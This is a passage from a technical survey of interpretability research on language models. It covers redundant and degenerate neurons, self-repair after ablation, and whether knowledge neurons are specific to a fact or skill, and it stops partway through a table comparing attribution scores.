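Redundancy complicates the idea that certain neurons hold a fact. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied "degenerate knowledge neurons", separate sets of neurons that can each express the same fact. In biology, "degenerate" describes different structures that can do the same job but also have jobs of their own. In the paper's illustration, two sets each hold the name of the dominant COVID-19 variant. One also holds the capital of China, and the other the capital of the United States.

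Chen and colleagues looked for such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. They started with the knowledge neurons for a fact and grouped those with strong connections in the weights. They kept the groups that gave the right answer a high enough probability when active, then suppressed these groups one after another. The answer's probability generally fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained, and by about 40% to 60% once they had suppressed the last group.

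Part of this pattern follows from keeping only groups that could express the fact. That selection doesn't guarantee the sharp drop at the end, so the drop is better evidence that the groups matter jointly. Around half of the answer's probability remained even after the drop, which suggests that other units also carry the fact.

Attention heads show similar redundancy. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Wang gave small GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens twice and measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. Fixing the five known induction heads at their average outputs removed 60.8% of this gain. Wang had also grouped heads by how well their weights connect. Fixing all 30 heads in the group that contains those five removed 94.7% of the gain, while fixing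 layer-matched random sets of 30 heads removed a median of 1.9%.

Each of the other 25 heads in the group has little effect on its own. But the five induction heads can't carry any information about the prompt once their outputs are fixed, so the additional 34 points of damage must come from heads that support copying by other routes.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a more extreme gap between single and joint damage in transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Some early-layer components had high gradient scores but did little damage when ablated alone. Ablating them together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating each alone. Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, which is true if the scores are meant to predict single-unit damage. But the joint result suggests that at least some of the scores reflect importance that the components share.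 In the toy model, too, the gradient score of 2 for $c$ is twenty times too high for $c$ alone but exactly right for $c$ and $d$ together.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) made compensation by later layers widely known. Researchers had already seen something similar in the indirect-object circuit, where "backup" heads contributed more after the heads that normally supply the name were removed.

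McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to that logit. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and reran the rest of the model.

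For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. To find out why it was smaller, they recalculated every later layer's direct effect after each ablation and added up the changes.

Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer's logit. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer with a direct effect of 1 would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

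The compensation was also quite regular. For attention layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later layers' compensation explained 92% of the variance. At that depth, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would make ablation harmless. Suppose a unit's output $x$ normally equals some input $u$, and a later unit adds $f$, so the final output is $x + f$. Under *erasure*, $f$ is always $-x$, so the final output is 0 whatever $x$ is. Under *self-repair*, $f$ is 0 as long as $x$ equals $u$, and becomes $u$ if $x$ changes. Setting $x$ to 0 then leaves the final output at $u$.

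Complete removal does no damage under either erasure or self-repair, so it can't tell them apart, but partial removal can. Halving $x$ changes $f$ to $-u/2$ under erasure, in proportion to what remains of $x$, but makes it jump all the way to $u$ under self-repair.

### Normalisation and individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to general text. They defined self-repair as

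$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{direct effect}$$

where both changes concern the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct answer.

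Some of the compensation comes from normalisation, the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. The model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. The output of a head that promotes the right answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left. If one head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the divisor enough to multiply the rest by 1.02, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even without any later unit compensating.

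Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values for individual tokens. The type of ablation also matters. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

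A few MLP neurons also contribute a lot to the compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but after the ablation of one head, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Often, such a neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated most varied between prompts. After the ablation of one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

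Self-repair reduces the damage from removing a head by a proportion that differs between heads, so it can change the order of units in the middle of the damage ranking. If the proportion were the same for every unit, the order would stay the same and a good ranking would still pass the ablation test. Rushing and Nanda think important units will often stand out anyway, because a few units matter far more than the rest.

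### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes one. It argues that the units that appear to compensate for an ablated unit already oppose it in the intact model, and that ablation only leaves them less to oppose.

The main experiments use statements that a model must judge true or false. Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the claim it makes and has the opposite answer. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on one prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to giving the unit a dose of

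$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. A dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

Zero and mean ablation are also doses, but the researcher doesn't control their size. Suppose the unit's average activation over all prompts is 2.2:

| Prompt | Activation | Partner's activation | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
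|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement A | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |
| False statement A | 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| True statement B | 3 | 2.6 | −14 | −3 |
| False statement B | 2.6 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Mean ablation nearly removes the signal for pair A, as intended. Zero ablation reverses it on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. For pair B, whose activations are close together, both methods give doses far outside the normal range.

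The study covers versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, it identifies one or two "core" neurons, and swapping them removes 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. It then examines 81 later units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. These units include MLP neurons and single directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs.

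At each dose, the researchers measured a later unit's contribution $E$ by replacing its activation with the one from the partner prompt and recording how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They found that

$$E(\lambda) \approx o + \gamma\lambda$$

for doses from −1 to 1, where $o$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each unit, apart from a small adjustment to $o$ for true and false statements. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit helps the right verdict more as the core signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight. If $\gamma$ is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes the core signal on. With $o = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, for example, a unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed.

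Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the indirect-object task in small GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

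### Did the opposition exist before the ablation?

If a unit switched on only after a loss, its line would stay flat until some threshold and then change. The lines are nearly straight, which is evidence against such a switch. Earlier results on MLP layers also fit the new account. McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that lowered the top answer's logit before any ablation, and Rushing and Nanda found neurons that did the same.

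The evidence for an exactly linear law is weaker. The test doses lie between the doses used for fitting, and the paper acknowledges that other smooth curves might predict them equally well. It also reports that units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so this result doesn't show that the slope in particular is fixed in the weights.

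A unit with a negative slope also doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer in the intact model. With $o = 3$ and $\gamma = -1$, a unit contributes 2 before any ablation and 3 once the core signal is gone. The eight known backup heads in the indirect-object circuit seem to behave more like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that their combined direct effect on the logit difference rose from +0.57 in the intact model to +1.68 after the removal of the three main name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. An existing connection could explain that rise, but "opposition" describes it poorly because the combined effect was already positive.

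*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to rescaling by normalisation, compared with about 30% in Rushing and Nanda. The lower figure doesn't refute the higher one, because they come from different interventions. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, but swapping one neuron's activation for another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

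The law has been shown mainly for one true-or-false task and one output position, and only for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1, the response levels off. The dose in a zero ablation can easily fall outside that range, as in the table, so the law can't yet predict how much compensation a typical zero ablation will cause. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may also hold only for units with recognisable truth-related words.

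### Removing one set before testing the next

If a backup unit is completely inactive until something else fails, no measurement of that unit in the intact model can show that it is a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for scores based on a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation damage. In the toy model, $d$ has a gradient of zero and removing it does no damage. The same would be true of a unit with no connection to the output. But after $c$ is removed, removing $d$ does 1.9 of damage, while removing the unconnected unit would still do none.

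The paper's method follows the same steps. It removes a known set of important units, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining unit has grown. This takes about two runs per candidate unit on each input, so the number of runs grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $2^n$. But the researcher must already know which set to remove first.

Removing the three main name-mover heads from small GPT-2 lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A method that starts by removing the three main heads scored 0.941 at picking out the backups, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The method's score fell to 0.40 when it started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

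They also tested whether the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads. With those heads removed, they held the eight backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence of compensation, because holding the backups fixed would have had no effect if they were duplicates that had been equally active all along.

The method predicts repair less well outside this circuit. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between its scores and measured repair was only 0.12. Heads labeled "backup" also don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed, while the effects of three others barely changed.

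Comparing the two directions of activation patching can detect interactions with less computation. For one main name-mover head, restoring its normal activation in a run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that activation from a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The gap shows that the head's effect depends heavily on the rest of the model, though it doesn't identify the units responsible.

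### When low damage counts against a high score

Some scores, such as gradient estimates of activation patching or zero ablation, are supposed to predict the damage from removing one unit alone. If such a score is high but removing the unit does little damage, the score is wrong, whatever the reason for the low damage.

A score for a unit's direct effect can be correct even if removing the unit does little damage. The right way to test the score is to remove the unit while holding all later units and the normalisation scale at their original values. If the logit falls by about as much as the score predicts, the score was correct and later changes offset the loss in the original ablation. If the logit barely changes, the score is wrong.

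A claim that the unit belongs to a mechanism, or helps to store a fact, requires a joint test:

| Reason for low single damage | Remove the unit and its possible partners | Remove the unit and hold later units fixed |
|---|---|---|
| It has a duplicate or is one of several voters | Much more damage than the single removals predict | Little damage |
| Later units compensate | Much more damage than the single removals predict | Damage close to the direct effect |
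| It doesn't matter for this behaviour | No more damage than removing the partners alone | Little damage |

Possible partners include neurons that often score highly together, units with strong weights connecting them, and units whose effects grow after another unit is removed. For a group as small as the six neurons for "an", one can test every subset. The damage from removing partners together also needs to be compared with the damage from using random partners from the same layers.

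Measuring performance by accuracy can make units look redundant when they aren't. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits. Two unrelated units each add 2 logits to that lead, and other units subtract 1. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both leaves the right answer 1 logit behind, so accuracy drops. The two effects on the logits add, and neither unit makes up for the loss of the other. A test that removes units together should therefore measure the logit difference as well as accuracy.

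Finding no partner is weaker evidence than finding one, because researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. In pruning, however, the set to test is already known. Units $c$ and $d$ rank lowest by single-unit damage, so pruning by that ranking would delete both and cause damage of 2. The only safe check is therefore to remove all the units marked for deletion together.

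## Whether the damage is specific to the knowledge or skill

Removing a set of units may do heavy damage because the model needs those units for everything it does. Suppose one score ranks set A highest for questions about capital cities and another ranks set B highest. The sets are the same size, and removing a random set of that size lowers accuracy on these questions by about 3 points.

| Set removed | Points lost on capitals | Average points lost on other tasks | Difference |
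|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The score that picked A does better in a ranking test that uses only questions about capitals. But removing A does almost as much damage on other questions, so the result is little evidence that A is specific to capitals. B is the better choice for editing or explaining what the model knows about capitals.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes small sets of "critical neurons" like A in three models with 70 billion parameters. Masking a whole set made performance collapse on every task tested, sometimes to zero, although masking any one of its neurons had little effect. A score that ranked these neurons first would pass a most-important-first test for almost any skill.

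### Measuring specificity

The simplest measure of specificity is the difference in the table's last column:

$$\text{specificity}(S) = D_{\text{target}}(S) - \text{average } D_{\text{other}}(S)$$

Some studies use the ratio instead, which is 1.05 for A and 20 for B. The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the damage. If removing a set causes a drop of 0.2 points on capitals and 0.01 points elsewhere, the ratio is also 20, though the removal does almost nothing.

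Both measures depend on how fragile each task is. If multi-digit arithmetic fails after any disturbance, removing even a random set might lower the arithmetic score by 30 points and other scores by 2, a difference of 28. One remedy is to calculate the same difference for random, layer-matched sets. Another is to keep the task fixed and vary the set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this with a "specificity gap", the damage to a task from removing its own set minus the average damage to that task from removing the sets found for other tasks. This cancels out the task's fragility, but the comparison is fair only if the sets are similar in size.

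The choice of other questions determines what a test can rule out. For a set that supposedly holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the expected results are:

| What the set carries | Original question | Rephrased question | Other capitals | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | Damage | Damage | None | None |
| The fact in one wording only | Damage | None | None | None |
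| Capitals in general | Damage | Damage | Damage | None |
| Something every task needs | Damage | Damage | Damage | Damage |

A comparison with random units can't show whether the damage is specific to one skill. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked in GPT-2 XL for neurons behind implicit causality, the tendency to expect "he" after "Gary scared Anna because" but "she" after "Gary feared Anna because". They ranked neurons by gradient times activation on half of their sentences and tested the ranking on the rest. Zeroing the top 50 lowered the logit difference between the expected and the unexpected word from 0.60 to 0.04, while zeroing 50 random neurons left it at 0.57. The ranking clearly predicts damage, but we would need to test the same ablation on other uses of pronouns to find out whether these neurons serve implicit causality or pronouns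 in general.

### Knowledge neurons

The longest dispute about specificity concerns knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues looked for them among the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT, using fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is". The prompts covered 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, called relations, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation.

They scored every neuron on every prompt with integrated gradients, measuring performance by the probability of the right answer and using zero as the replacement value. They computed each score by changing only one neuron, so it equals the damage from zeroing that neuron alone, apart from the error of averaging the gradient over only 20 points.

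They then filtered the neurons in two stages. On each prompt, they kept neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Then, across the different wordings of each fact, they initially kept neurons that passed the first stage on more than 70% of the prompts. They reasoned that a neuron for the fact should recur in most wordings, while a neuron for a particular word or grammatical form should not. They adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

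This left 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same filter to the neurons with the largest activations. Zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.47%. This is a weak baseline, because its neurons were about as active on random text as on text that stated the fact, and facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them, about half. The suppression test also isn't independent of the score, since both measure what happens when a neuron's activation goes to zero. The test does add evidence that the effects persist when about four neurons are zeroed together.

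Two smaller experiments give better evidence of specificity. In one, Dai and colleagues rewrote the value vectors of about four neurons to replace one answer with another, which changed the model's prediction in 48.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for random neurons. In the other, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the facts of one relation and set their value vectors to zero. The rise in loss below is the logarithm of the ratio between the perplexities they report.

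| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss | Rise in loss on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38.3 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

In every row, the damage is much larger on the erased relation than on the others. However, the birthplace perplexity of 1,450 before the erasure means that BERT typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.07%, so there was little knowledge to erase. The rows for citizenship and work location are more informative. They show that the damage is specific to a kind of fact, which is a weaker claim than that it is specific to one fact.

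### Grammar, routing and random neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The search found one BERT neuron for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and another for every pair with "these" or "those". It found neither neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number.

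Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which tokens occur together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

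If a neuron for plurals passes both the search and the suppression test, passing them can't show that a neuron stores a fact. But one method can find several kinds of unit, so their result doesn't show that the neurons found for facts do something other than store them.

Zeroing the neurons also reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right word and the wrong one. This is evidence about how necessary the neurons are, not how specific they are. Most choices may have stayed the same because the model scored the right word well above the wrong one, or because other units carried the same information.

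*Darkness Visible* (2026) challenges specificity more directly, because it found many of the same neurons among the top scorers for different facts. It selected the 20 neurons in one layer with the highest integrated-gradients scores for each of 20 prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of a prompt's 20 neurons came from the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons route information and that the facts arrive through attention.

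The repeated neurons are good evidence that the layer does not store individual facts, though 20 prompts is a small sample. The rise in probability is harder to interpret, because a high positive score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. A rise after zeroing 20 neurons together suggests either that they interact strongly or that they were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability.

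Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, compared knowledge neurons with random neurons in GPT-J. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the right answer's probability on 72.4% of prompts, while zeroing equally many random neurons lowered it on 82.6%. These percentages don't measure how far the probability fell, so many of the falls from random neurons could be tiny. Even so, a fall in the answer's probability is weak evidence that a neuron has anything to do with the fact.

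### Rephrased questions

If a fact has its own neurons, we should find the same ones however the question is worded. Huang and colleagues worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways and found that the knowledge neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% on average.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, defined a consistency score for each fact:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

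If three wordings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, two of the six neurons appear for more than one wording, so the score is 0.33. This measure is lenient, because the score would be zero if a neuron had to appear for all three wordings.

They tried three localisation methods, all related to integrated gradients, and called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. The share of facts that were inconsistent under all three methods was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores are low throughout. In LLaMA3-8B, the average was 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 for consistent ones.

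Low overlap could come from noise, since a neuron just above the cut-off for one wording may fall just below it for the next. Erasing the neurons is a better test. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. The first three measures run from 0 to 1. High values mean that the erasure worked on the original question, worked on rephrasings, and did not affect answers to unrelated questions.

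| Neurons erased | Original question | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording did affect the rephrasings, but it also damaged answers to unrelated questions and doubled perplexity. Part of that damage may come from removing so many neurons, and erasing a random set of the same size would show how much.

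Chen, Cao and their co-authors infer that neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use, but their third method is evidence against the strongest version of that view. It ranks neurons by their average score across wordings minus a penalty for variation. Erasing the top-ranked neurons worked on rephrasings almost as well as erasing them all, and did very little damage elsewhere. So even for these "inconsistent" facts, different wordings seem to share some neurons, which a search on a single prompt tends to miss.

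Editing methods that change MLP weights have similar trouble when a prompt is reworded. Niu and colleagues used one called ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache. The edited model still recommended a dentist when asked about "tooth pain".

### Neurons for a skill

Huang and colleagues argue that a model's abilities can be localised even though single facts can't. Their method averages integrated-gradients scores over a whole dataset and keeps the neurons whose averages are far from the rest. To check the result, they split each dataset in two and compared the neurons found with each half. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the overlap in Llama2-7B was 96.42%, and the selected neurons made up 0.14% of the total.

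A difference in sample size exaggerates the contrast between 96.42% and 37.3%. Splitting GSM8K leaves about 800 problems in each half, and averaging 800 scores reduces random variation by a factor of about 28, but the figure for single facts compares one prompt with another. A fair comparison would average over the same number of prompts for both.

High overlap also doesn't show that the neurons are specific to maths. Huang and colleagues erased the neurons for each dataset and measured accuracy on the others. These are the points lost in Llama2-7B:

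| Neurons erased | Emotion labels | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 16 | 37 | 4.2 |
| Emotion labels | 14 | 36 | 5.8 |
| Code | 16 | 2.6 | 8 |

Erasing the maths neurons lowered the emotion score by 16 points, slightly more than the 14 points lost by erasing the emotion neurons, so the specificity gap for emotion is −2 points. The gap for code is 8 − 5 = 3 points. Maths has no figure because Llama2-7B solved none of the GSM8K problems before ablation, so the score could not fall. Erasing random neurons lowered the emotion and code scores by at most 0.13 points. These "capability neurons" therefore resemble set A in the opening table, since erasing them does much more damage than erasing random neurons but harms other tasks nearly as much.

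Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the neurons they had located. Training those found with GSM8K raised GSM8K accuracy by 25 points, but training those found with the emotion data raised it by 24. The researchers attribute the overlap to abilities that both tasks need, such as reading comprehension. They may well be right, but if so, the neurons aren't specific to mathematical skill.

### Removing the neurons that every question uses

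One can build specificity into the score itself. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) turned questions into multiple-choice form, so that the model answers with a single letter however long the correct answer is. They scored the neurons of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with integrated gradients, summed over three prompt templates. They then multiplied each score by

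$$\log \frac{N}{n + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number for which the neuron scores highly. With 552 questions, this weight is 4.5 for a neuron that scores highly on 5 of them and 0.7 for one that scores highly on 275. They also dropped "common neurons", which scored highly on more than 30% of questions. Projecting these onto the vocabulary gave option letters, months, punctuation and words such as "and". The procedure left between 11 and 17 neurons per question on average, depending on the subject or language.

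They tested the neurons on 552 questions in six school subjects and 600 questions in six languages. For each question, they zeroed its neurons and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, both on that question and on questions from unrelated fields. The table gives the ratio of the two changes in Llama-2-7B.

| Neurons zeroed | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 1.0 |
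| Largest activations | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| New score, common neurons kept | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| New score, common neurons removed | 5.6 | 36.0 |

On school subjects, ablating knowledge neurons did as much damage on unrelated questions as on the questions they were selected for. Most of the improvement came from removing the common neurons. The Mistral-7B results supported the same conclusions.

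The researchers also counted how often suppression changed the model's answer, which helps because a ratio of 36 could still come from a tiny effect on unrelated questions. The answer changed for 18.2% of the subject questions and 24.8% of the language questions, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Suppressing knowledge neurons changed 3.8% and 16.0% of the answers, respectively.

The comparison leaves out two of the controls described above. It doesn't measure damage to other questions in the same subject, so the neurons found for a biology question might matter for biology in general. It also doesn't test the same questions outside the multiple-choice format. Because the score already penalises neurons that matter for many questions in these datasets, new unrelated questions would be a stricter test.

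### Consistency against specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both properties on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study scored units with either a version of integrated gradients or relevance patching and selected the top 10%. A task's set contained the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

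| Units and score | Median share of an example's units in the task's set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The heads and layers recur from one example to the next largely because every task uses them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. On most tasks, removing the task's set did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and layers, so these sets pass the usual control even though they aren't specific to their tasks. The five GPT-2 copying heads that Huang tested on addition seem to be a milder case of the same problem. Addition is an exception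 in the newer study, where removing the components exclusive to its set cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The neurons are much more specific, but few recur across examples. The share that recurs is low partly because the 10% cut-off is generous. The smallest of these models has 229,376 MLP neurons, so 10% is about 23,000 per example, and 3.9% of that is about 900. A stable core of several hundred neurons, plus thousands that vary with the example, would produce these figures. Removing only the recurring neurons did substantial damage on most tasks, though it left accuracy unchanged on indirect objects. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem.

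### What defenders of localisation can still claim

The evidence against knowledge neurons most strongly undermines the claim that a handful of neurons holds a fact for every purpose, while narrower claims have better support.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to an entity, such as a person or place, across prompts about its different attributes. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six layers. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 but left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. The intervention had a substantial entity-specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. The search usually found the same neuron for misspellings of Obama's name, and results were similarly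 stable for acronyms and for names in other languages.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the entity's name with a placeholder and activated the entity's neuron there. On questions the model could normally answer, the first token of a right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. This is good evidence that single neurons can give access to facts about an entity, but not that each fact has its own neuron, since suppressing the Obama neuron affects many facts at once. Reversing an activation is a stronger intervention than zeroing it, so the results don't show how much damage zeroing would do. The effects were weaker in the other six models they examined.

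The other claim concerns a fact in one question format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained on-off masks over all the attention heads and MLP neurons instead of ranking these units by a score. Each mask targeted one combination of a fact and a format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. The training favored masks that removed few units, damaged that combination and left other facts and formats alone.

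In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing the units selected for one combination of fact and format lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. The test questions used wordings that were not used in training, so the units are not tied to one phrasing within a format. Results for three other models were similar.

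To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues combine the controls into an entanglement score:

$$\text{Ent} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1 - \text{target loss}) + \text{loss on other facts} + \text{loss in other formats}\big]$$

Lower scores are better. If the losses in the opening table are shares of the original accuracy, and the loss elsewhere is the same for other facts and other formats, then A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.27. Removing nothing scores 0.33, so A is worse than no ablation by this measure. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges or chooses between given answers.

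The training searched directly for specific sets, so it shows that such sets exist, but not that an attribution score would find them or how many other sets could have the same effect. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the units for a format lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in steps first. A test that uses only direct answers can therefore make a fact look more thoroughly erased than it is.

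## Comparisons of scoring methods on the same models

Most of the results so far come from studies that tested one or two scores, each with its own models, units and measure of damage. A few studies have tested several scores with the same ablations, which makes it easier to tell whether a score did well because it is good or because the test was easy.

### Seven scores for weight rows

Eswar and colleagues compared seven scores in five models, from LLaMA-3.2-1B (376,832 weight rows) to Gemma-3-12B (3.5 million). For each score, they ranked all of a model's attention and MLP rows together and zeroed rows from either end of the ranking in steps of 5%. They computed the scores on 128 passages of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on 256 others.

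Three of the seven are attribution scores: relevance propagation, integrated gradients with 16 points, and the average of a row's ranks under those two. Three are simpler: the average size of a row's weights, weight size times the activations that feed the row, and the average size of the row's output. The seventh assigns random numbers. The table gives perplexity after zeroing the 30% of rows that each score ranks lowest:

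| Score | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Average of the two ranks | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |
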